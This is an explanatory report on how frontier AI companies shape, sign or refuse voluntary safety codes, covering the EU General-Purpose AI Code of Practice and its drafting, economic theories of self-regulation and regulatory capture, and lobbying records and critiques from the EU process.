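# Industry influence on voluntary AI safety codes, and how boards and public bodies respond

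## What voluntary AI safety codes are and how they come to be written

A voluntary AI safety code is a set of safety commitments that a company may sign or decline without breaking the law. Since 2023, the American, British and South Korean governments and the European Union have asked frontier developers to sign such codes. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The commitments mostly concern testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting it from theft, and telling governments or the public what the tests found. The companies a code is meant to restrain usually help write it, and any of them can reject the result. This gives them a chance to weaken the rules, but it also gives the people drafting the rules access to engineers who know how the models work.

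Unlike a code, a law carries penalties for any company that ignores it, whether or not the company agreed to it. A technical standard is harder to distinguish from a code, because a company may decline to follow either. In the EU, official standardisation bodies write "harmonised" standards by consensus, following a procedure set by regulation. Under *Recital 117* of the EU AI Act, a company that follows a suitable harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming it complies. Following a code brings a weaker benefit. A company safety framework is a developer's own published plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models, which the developer writes and can revise alone. Some codes require their signatories to have a framework and specify what it must contain.

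### The codes of 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 President Biden gathered seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published by the White House, lists the eight promises they made. The companies promised to attack their own models to find faults ("red-teaming"), with outside experts taking part. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and fund research on societal risks. The eighth promise places little restraint on the companies, since it commits them to building AI that helps with problems such as cancer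 and climate change.

The commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on release. The red-teaming commitment therefore applied to no product the public could use at the time. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The text contains no penalty for breaking them.

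It does not name a drafter either. In the fact sheet of the same day, preserved as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, the administration announced that it had "secured" the commitments. It added that Vice President Harris had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and that officials had consulted twenty other governments. These details are equally consistent with the White House writing the text and the companies accepting it, or the companies writing it and the White House accepting it. The White House announced eight more signatories that September, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration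 Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them, including Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral AI from France. The UK government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies' central promise was to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

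This goes much further than the 2023 text and is, on paper, a promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government. It may later change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosing them would do harm disproportionate to the benefit. It is again unclear who wrote the commitments. The UK government announced that Britain and South Korea had "secured" them, while AGORA classes the document as a private-sector proposal.

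The Seoul text has no penalty either. *From Code to Compliance* (2025), by Lisa Soder and Ema Prović of the think tank interface, describes the commitments as lacking any oversight mechanism, which leaves public pressure to enforce them. At the earlier Bletchley summit, in 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to government testing before release. But by late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

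The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and 26 companies had signed by 1 August, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also lists xAI, which signed only one chapter. The Commission gives no reason for the lower number, though signatories may withdraw at any time.

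In 2026 the United States returned to voluntary agreements. In August the White House went over a framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others for vetting models before release, but kept the text secret (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On 29 September six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

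### The legal position of the EU Code

Unlike the others in this sequence, the EU Code is backed by a binding law, the AI Act, which sets the duties. Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) to document the model and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Providers placing new models on the EU market have had to meet these duties since 2 August 2025, whether or not they signed the Code. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.

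The EU AI Act states companies' duties broadly and leaves open how to meet them. Harmonised standards would normally fill in the detail, but they take years to write, and Soder and Prović describe the Code as a way to bridge the gap. Article 56 of the Act provides the legal basis. It instructs the AI Office, the European Commission department that oversaw the drafting and enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, to encourage such codes. On 1 August 2025, the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, published their finding that the Code was adequate. Signatories could then cite their adherence to the Code to show that they complied with the Act, although the Code's objectives, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing also simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator, because the Commission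 has undertaken to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code.

A company that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance by other adequate means. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

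Companies can be fined for breaching the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* explains that the Commission considers a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every measure in place. Its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

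The European Commission maintains that the Code imposes no obligations and adds nothing to the Act. A critique in Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, argued during the drafting that the Code would in practice shape how the Commission reads the Act, and that the EU's top court would treat it as part of EU law. These positions are partly compatible. A company can decline to sign without breaking any law, but if the gap analysis is the Commission's preferred way of judging companies that decline, they still have to compare their practices with the Code. Even a company that doesn't intend to sign therefore has a reason to care about the wording.

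The original Article 56 allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which on one reading would have made the code the only accepted way to comply. A 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power. The amended article keeps another power, under which the Commission could have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025. During the drafting, that possibility gave companies a reason to help finish a code they could accept.

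The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, except that the transparency measures exempt free and open-source models without systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a written safety framework, risk assessments at set points in a model's life, safeguards and cybersecurity, clear responsibility for risk inside the company, and reports to the AI Office. Much of this resembles OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing frameworks, though Soder and Prović find the Code more specific about what to test, when, and how to document it. They report that its drafters expected the chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time, and that about 33 models exceeded the computation threshold in July 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one provider can have several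 models above the threshold.

A company may sign some chapters and not others. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

The EU has a separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. It supports Article 50 of the Act and concerns whether people can find out that a picture or video is AI-generated. The code has its own signatories, and signing it is no evidence of how a company handles systemic risk.

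### How the EU Code came to be written

The idea of relying on codes apparently came from national governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to putting general-purpose models under untested legal norms and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators added codes of practice to the AI Act in the closing talks, of which there is no public record.

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and held the opening plenary online on 30 September, with nearly 1,000 people attending. The Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process. The AI Office chose the unpaid chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. One of the four working groups covered transparency and copyright. The other three each took one part of systemic risk: how to identify and assess it,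 how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should govern itself internally.

In each round, the chairs issued a draft, participants commented in meetings or in writing, and the chairs revised it. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and ran to 36 pages. The second, on 19 December, ran to 66, and the third followed on 11 March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Another round of written and oral exchanges took place between the third draft and the final text, which was the longest interval without a public draft.

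Model providers had more access to the chairs than other participants did. They had dedicated workshops with the chairs in every round, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justified on the grounds that they were the Code's main addressees. Other participants had live contact with the chairs mainly in plenary sessions, where few could speak, though a chair was free to meet anyone who asked. The Act makes a similar distinction, allowing the AI Office to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". There is a case for this, since only providers bear the duties and can sign. But any influence the companies had on the Code came partly from the process legislators set up.

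Unlike members of a European standards committee, the chairs did not need to reach consensus. They could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and at times they did. Outsiders cannot easily learn why the chairs accepted one request and rejected another, because every chair signed a declaration that forbids disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Some information is still public. For example, Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* records whom Alexander Peukert, a co-chair responsible for the copyright rules, met and on what subject.

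### Influence, dilution and capture

Arguments about these codes tend to confuse influence, dilution and regulatory capture. Influence is any effect that a company's efforts have on what a code contains, who signs it or how strictly anyone applies it. Dilution is a change between drafts that makes a commitment narrower, optional, vaguer or harder to check. A reader can find it by comparing the drafts, without knowing who asked for the change. Regulatory capture is a much stronger charge. It means that rules consistently serve the regulated industry instead of the public, because of that industry's efforts.

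Suppose the first draft of a code requires each signatory to have an external assessor test every release, including updates, for six weeks beforehand. An external assessor is a person or body outside the company that tests its models or audits its safety measures. A developer objects that it ships security patches every week, and that the rule would leave each known flaw open for six weeks while the assessor worked. The drafters agree, and their second draft requires the six weeks only for new models and for updates that raise a model's score on a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests by more than a stated margin.

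The change is dilution because it narrows the commitment, and influence because the developer brought it about. It also makes the commitment a little harder to check, because the company runs the tests that determine whether the assessor comes. But the public may well be better off with the second draft, since users get patches sooner and assessors spend their time on models that might do new kinds of harm. The change is not capture. Capture would start to look likely if the drafters granted requests like this whenever a company made them, turned down equally good ones from everybody else, and set the margin so high that no update ever reached it.

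## Theory: why a company would shape, sign or refuse a code it need not follow

Companies often sign safety codes they could legally ignore. Some pay lobbyists to change the text first, and others refuse to sign. Economists and political scientists who studied older industries such as chemicals, oil and trucking offer four main explanations. A company may want to prevent a law, protect a reputation it shares with its competitors, raise those competitors' costs, or give the industry control of the rules. One company can have all of these motives, but each leads to different expectations about who signs, when, and what they ask for.

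### Heading off a law

Consumers who want a law have to organise and press legislators, and they will do so only if the law would improve matters enough to justify the effort. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares such a campaign to a new competitor's entry into a market. Established firms usually deter a competitor by making entry unprofitable. In this model, they deter consumers from entering politics by voluntarily behaving better, which leaves consumers less to gain from a law. The paper also tests the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. It finds that firms cut their releases when the threat grew.

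The company may be bargaining with a government. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model an agreement between a regulator and a polluter who both know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. They revisit such agreements in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Both sides can gain from a deal because the firm keeps more freedom over how it meets the goal and the regulator spends less on administration.

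If companies sign codes to head off a law, they should sign when a law looks likely, offer the code as a substitute while opposing the law, and lose interest when the threat fades. A rush to sign when no law was likely would be evidence against this explanation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests instead that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger, in that case a tax. The White House commitments of 2023, which the companies meant to keep until regulation arrived, fit either explanation. Choosing between them would require knowing how likely a law was at the time.

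Suppose a law would cost each firm in an industry 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, so each firm's expected cost is 40. If a code cuts that chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to 10, so the code is worth signing if it costs the firm at most 30.

Now suppose the firm could lobby against the law. Lobbying costs 5 and, if there is no code, cuts the chance of a law to 20%. If the firm lobbies and refuses the code, it pays 5 plus an expected 20 from the law, or 25 in all. If it signs without lobbying, it pays for the code plus the remaining expected 10 from the law. It will therefore accept a code costing at most 15, half as much as before. The firm may not have to lobby to get this weaker code, if the government believes that it could. Once it has spent the 5, the most it will accept drops to 10, because that money is gone whether or not it signs. So lobbying against a bill can weaken a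 code even if the lobbyists never mention the code.

A firm may do better still by refusing while the others sign. Suppose ten firms are considering the code that costs 30, and one refuses. Its refusal raises the chance of a law only from 10% to 13%. The holdout saves 30 and takes on 3 in extra expected cost, so it gains 27. Each of the nine signatories also bears an extra 3. If all ten refuse, and each refusal adds three percentage points, the chance of a law goes back to 40%.

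The conflict is clearer with a code that costs 20. If every firm signs, each has a total expected cost of 30, compared with 40 if none do. But a single firm that refuses while the rest sign has an expected cost of only 13. Voluntary codes sometimes survive this incentive to refuse. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that had to meet a joint emissions target or face a tax, and found that a subgroup of firms had reason to take part even though others would free-ride. In the example, a firm would sign a code costing 20 if its refusal would end the agreement and return the chance of a law to 40%. There are few frontier developers, and the absence of a large one is conspicuous, so they probably gain less by refusing than the lone refuser whose expected cost is 13.

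The arithmetic assumes that firms know these chances and care only about average cost. A firm that fears a ruinous law will pay more than 30 to avoid it. The example also treats money spent on the code as wasted if the law passes anyway. If all of that spending counted towards complying with the law, the most a firm would pay for the code would rise from 30 to about 33. That limit would fall if legislators were likely to copy the code into law, because signing would then reduce the chance of a law by less and might raise it.

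The example also assumes that the code's only benefit is a smaller chance of a law. Of the example's assumptions, this one fits the EU Code worst, because legislators had already passed the AI Act when Meta refused to sign. Once a law has passed, signing can benefit a company only through cheaper compliance, a better reputation or easier dealings with the regulator. Innes and Sam (2008) include lighter scrutiny, with fewer inspections, among the motives for voluntary environmental action. With the law already in place, one would expect companies to lobby over the wording of the rules, not over whether to have any.

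### Protecting a shared reputation

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt other chemical companies too. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and in the industry's own polls most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

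King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe what the chemical companies were protecting as a "reputational" commons. A commons is a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, that any user can damage at the expense of all. Unlike overfishing, which hurts the fishermen themselves, pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through what people think of it. This is a weakness in such codes, because a trade association can serve its members by improving public opinion without reducing pollution.

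If companies sign to protect a shared reputation, codes should appear after scandals and in industries that people distrust. Jennifer Nash, writing for the National Academies, found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control. The largest and best-known companies should join most readily, because they have the most to lose from another company's accident. Companies with poor records may also join, because membership lets them look like other members and, after an accident, argue that they followed accepted practice. This works only while outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones.

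King and Lenox checked these expectations against Responsible Care, which remains the main test of what a code without penalties achieves. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to verify the results. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments of 2024 give signatories similar discretion, since each developer sets its own risk thresholds.

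The study covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 American chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the members owned roughly a third of the plants. The other firms served as the comparison group. King and Lenox took emissions data from reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, because large plants emit more and some branches are dirtier than others. They then scored each plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

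Larger, better-known and more specialised chemical companies were more likely to be members, as the reputation explanation implies. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry were also more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period, which left little change to analyse. They are therefore more confident that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

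Even the weaker conclusion calls for caution. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over these years. Its rate of improvement rose after 1989, but the increase came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the public's attention to companies outside it. If so, it did some good that would look like failure when members are compared with non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, and so looked dirtier at the start than they were. The statistical models explained only a small part of why some firms improved and others didn't.

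Later estimates that correct for firms' choice to join also show more pollution at members' plants than at comparable plants, but fewer accidents. An accident had done much to prompt the programme, so companies may have worked hardest on the danger that had hurt their reputation.

The industry changed the programme after the original research. By 2002, as Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed certification by a third party. King and Lenox had proposed that "informed outsiders" with the power to punish might be what such codes lacked. They pointed to the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which had a better record and a government regulator behind it that could order a shutdown. King later listed impartial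 evaluation and an outside threat among the marks of effective programmes, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

Certification alone seems to have done little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. One possible reason is that the original codes prescribed management practices and left the results to each firm. If the new system did the same, a certifier could confirm that a company had a procedure for reducing waste without checking whether it produced less waste. External assessors of AI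 companies could have the same problem if they check only that a company has a safety framework and that its staff follow it.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from an expensive rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm loses a lot of money by selling cheaply and recovers it only if smaller rivals leave the market. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, even if none of them leaves, because they produce less and the large firm can then charge more or take their customers. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

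The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that accept the market price. When the fringe's costs rise, it supplies less and the price goes up. The dominant firm is sure to gain if, at its old level of output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a testing rule raises the cost per unit by 4 for the small firms and by 1 for the large firm, and the price rises by 2. The large firm then earns 1 more per unit and the small firms earn 2 less. But if buyers can easily do without the product, the price hardly rises and the large firm loses too. A company's willingness to accept a costly rule is therefore weak evidence that it is acting for the public good.

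A voluntary code is a poor way to burden rivals, because they can decline to sign it. It works better if customers insist on a signature, regulators make things harder for companies that don't sign, or legislators later turn the code into law. Innes and Sam say one possible motive for voluntary action is the hope of bringing about stricter standards that burden rivals. If large companies have this motive, we would expect them to ask for rules that bind everyone and to favour requirements with high fixed costs, such as a dedicated testing team, which they can spread over more sales. Smaller companies would object, as Cohere, a smaller AI developer, has done in complaining about incumbents.

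If a rule burdens small firms more than large ones, that does not prove anyone intended it to. The economist Sam Peltzman notes that large firms can much more easily bear the rules requiring drug makers to prove their products safe and effective (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). The American bank reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of the market. Both sets of rules may still have benefited the public on balance. A better sign of motive is how a large company responds to an exemption for small ones. A company that wants safer products at tolerable cost may well accept the exemption, while one that wants to burden its rivals would be expected to oppose it.

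### Capture and the evidence needed to prove it

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), went further than any of these accounts, proposing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He argued that a rule favouring one industry costs each voter very little, so few voters bother to learn about it. The industry gains a great deal, and can offer a political party votes, money and campaign work in return. A politician who refuses large industries such favours will face well-funded efforts to elect somebody else.

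Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract newcomers who would take a share. By his count, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Small firms also benefit, because they have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the American system of oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily intake, against 3.8% for the largest. If Stigler was right, a code captured by industry should protect existing companies, including some weak ones, and the regulator should keep favouring them when applying it.

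Stigler's own evidence was thin. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railways ran longer routes and so had less to fear from trucks. This agrees with the theory, but a correlation between interests and rules does not show how the rules came about. He also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers and vets, and conceded that the results were not robust. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Later writers made the article nearly synonymous with "regulatory capture", but Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

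Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard of proof. Under their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critic must show a repeated departure from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A lobbying record can establish action and an internal memo may establish intent, but the critic also needs evidence that the public was repeatedly left worse off.

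Carpenter and Moss apply this standard to a letter often cited in the older literature as proof of capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to come to share the railways' view. The letter is a prediction and contains no evidence of what the commission went on to do. In a later chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe a similar misreading of radio regulation. Historians had blamed established broadcasters for the government's refusal to open more frequencies in 1927, but new research found no sign of improper pressure from them, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

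The public interest is the hardest part of the standard to apply, because people disagree about what it is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the aims that legislators wrote into statute. For the EU Code, this means asking whether a change between drafts made the Code worse at securing what the AI Act requires. The American commitments and the Seoul text are not based on a statute, so a charge of capture there depends much more on the critic's own view of what the public needs.

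Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if the rule still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without the rule. Suppose a rule would bring a net gain of 40. If industry influence reduces that gain by 20, the capture is weak and the sensible response is to repair the rule. A reduction of 50 would leave a net loss of 10, so the capture would be strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect strong capture is rare. They also think companies now press to loosen rules, which the two call corrosive capture, more often than companies use rules to keep competitors out. If that holds for AI codes, a reviewer checking for capture should look first for missing or softened duties.

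A rival explanation is that companies know more than officials about what is workable. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose analysis Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest may still make decisions that favour industry on complex subjects, because they depend on it for specialised information. Those decisions may even be the best available, if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. But the same dependence can do harm without any bribe or threat when regulators absorb the industry's outlook and come to believe that its agenda serves the public, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture.

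An observer can sometimes distinguish expertise from undue influence by looking at what a company asked for. Its engineers know better than outsiders how long a test takes, or which safeguard would make a product unusable. They have no such advantage in judging whether the company should publish its results or protect employees who report problems. If drafters give way mostly on testing schedules, and independent engineers find the reasons sound, expertise is enough to explain the changes. It explains them much less well if drafters also give way on publication and whistleblower protection. This comparison is difficult for the EU Code because the chairs have promised to keep their reasons confidential.

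## Lobbying records and insider accounts from the EU Code

The chairs of the EU Code promised to keep the drafting confidential, so outsiders have had to rely on companies' lobbying papers and on what other participants would tell them. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl released on 30 April 2025, draws on interviews with people who took part in the drafting and on confidential papers that companies submitted to national governments. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics, and they concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to get a much weaker Code.

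The groups do not state how many people they interviewed or how they chose them. Most of the interviewees they name work for civil society groups, think tanks or writers' organisations, and the evidence about the companies comes mainly from the companies' own documents. The investigation is therefore better evidence of how the process looked to people outside the companies than of what the companies told the chairs in private. It was published ten weeks before the final text, so it covers only the first three drafts.

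### Access to the chairs

Most of the difference in access came from workshops that the chairs held only for model providers. The reported list of invitees included fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The fifteen made up nearly half of the list, so it must have had a little over thirty names.

About 350 other organisations took part through working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They had to submit questions in advance on Slido, an online polling tool where participants voted for each other's questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, told the researchers that there was no chat function and participants could react to speakers only with emojis. The deadline for requesting a speaking slot could pass before the document under discussion was released.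 Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and van der Geest recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

Sources also told the researchers that other participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a promise to circulate them. If that is right, it matters more than the number of meetings, because rights groups could not have answered arguments they had not heard. The chairs would have had to judge many of the companies' claims about cost or feasibility without hearing from anyone who had a reason to dispute them.

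At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in the process. This was true by head count, since only a little over thirty of the nearly 400 organisations approved to take part were model providers. But industry as a whole made up nearly half of participants and civil society only 11%, according to the European Partnership for Democracy, which criticised the Code's treatment of risks to elections. Many of the industry participants were presumably not model developers, and some may have wanted stricter rules for developers.

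The chairs made the decisions and participants did not vote, so head counts mattered less than the chance to persuade the chairs. In a one-hour meeting, thirty organisations could have two minutes each, compared with about ten seconds each for 350.

The Commission rejected the charge of unequal access. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quoted its spokesman Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same chance and the same means to take part. The claim about equal means is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the drafting, which includes the workshops for providers. Regnier may have meant the plenaries and written submissions, which were open to every participant, but providers also had their workshops.

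The workshops may still have been reasonable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested that they could be seen as a compromise, in which the Commission gave providers direct access and also included civil society, which the AI Act did not require. The Commission could have kept this arrangement and addressed much of the objection by circulating the minutes.

Not all civil society groups shared the investigation's view of the process. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some accused the AI Office of giving US companies privileged access, while others praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier. Those barriers would have favoured large companies even if everyone had attended the same meetings, because civil society groups often had just one or two people following the entire process.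 Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, though only part of that can have gone on the Code.

### What the companies asked for

In a confidential paper from early 2025, Meta called the Code's second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft made similar complaints in papers they sent to member states. Both also used identical words to ask the drafters to stop treating large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk that every signatory must assess. The researchers infer that the two competitors coordinated their positions. That is likely, though each could have copied the passage from a trade association.

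Copyright apparently caused the most conflict. The employers' federation BusinessEurope told a Swedish ministry that copyright was the "make or break" chapter of the Code. One of the researchers' anonymous sources, who worked on AI governance at a non-profit, had also seen companies resist external evaluation and risk mitigation, but far less strongly. If this person is right, the hardest lobbying concerned a chapter that has little to do with severe risks from AI, so the copyright fight may not be good evidence of what happened to the safety rules.

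Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's public lobbying register, lists six papers on the Code. Google sent the first, of 11 pages, to the economics ministry on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. On 15 January 2025, within four weeks of the second draft, it sent the same ministry a 102-page paper, longer than the 66-page draft itself. Four shorter papers followed in February, two to the finance ministry, one to the ministry for digital affairs and transport, and one to members of parliament. In the entry, Google says it wants to ensure that the Code contains workable obligations that match the AI Act's requirements.

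A company had good reason to persuade these ministries. They did not write the Code, but member states sit on the AI Board, which had to assess it.

In the two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, one of the papers for the finance ministry, Google objected to mandatory third-party risk assessments, saying they could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It preferred broad size bands to exact parameter counts, and called the required detail on training infrastructure and energy use disproportionate. It complained that writing reports every six months would keep essential staff from their work. On copyright, it wanted companies to have to make only "reasonable efforts" to check the datasets they acquire and respect rights holders' opt-outs. It also warned of burdens on car makers, chemical firms, drug companies and insurers, all important industries in Germany.

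The finance ministry's paper describes the leaders of the Code's working groups as "members of civil society". On the same day, Google sent members of parliament a one-page German paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, which correctly describes them as academic experts. An official who read only the English version might have thought that campaigners were writing the Code.

Expertise could explain a concession to Google on publishing details of its training infrastructure, because its engineers know better than officials whether that would help an attacker. It could not explain a concession on how hard a company should have to try to respect an author's refusal, because the engineers don't know better than officials on that question.

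### Complaints from legislators and rights holders

In March 2025, lawmakers who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Fortune (2025) reported that they were worried the EU was considering weaker rules in response to lobbying by US companies and pressure from the Trump administration. They complained that the third draft of the Code made assessing and reducing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary". Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts seven signatories, all members of the European Parliament who had steered the Act through Parliament or followed it for their political groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counts eight current and former members.

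Few people know better than these lawmakers what the Parliament wanted from the Act. But the Parliament had to agree the text with the member states, and Google also appealed to the legislators' decisions, arguing that the second draft revived ideas they had debated and rejected. The lawmakers and Google could both be right, because they were complaining about different drafts and largely different subjects. The letter is good evidence that some of the Act's negotiators thought the third draft fell short of the Act, but much weaker evidence of why the chairs had changed the text, since the chairs did not have to give the lawmakers their reasons either.

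Further complaints concerned the months after the third draft, when the public saw no new text. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion article of 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, by CAIDP, an advocacy group that wanted the Commission to resist industry pressure, describes workshops planned for 2 and 3 July where the Commission would try to persuade AI companies to sign. The companies were to see the final text, including copyright provisions that had not circulated before.

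If the text was final by then, the workshops gave companies an early look at it but no chance to change it. They are better evidence of how much the Commission wanted companies to sign than of industry influence on the text. After the Code came out a week later, Dawn reported that EU officials rejected claims that industry pressure had watered it down in the preceding months.

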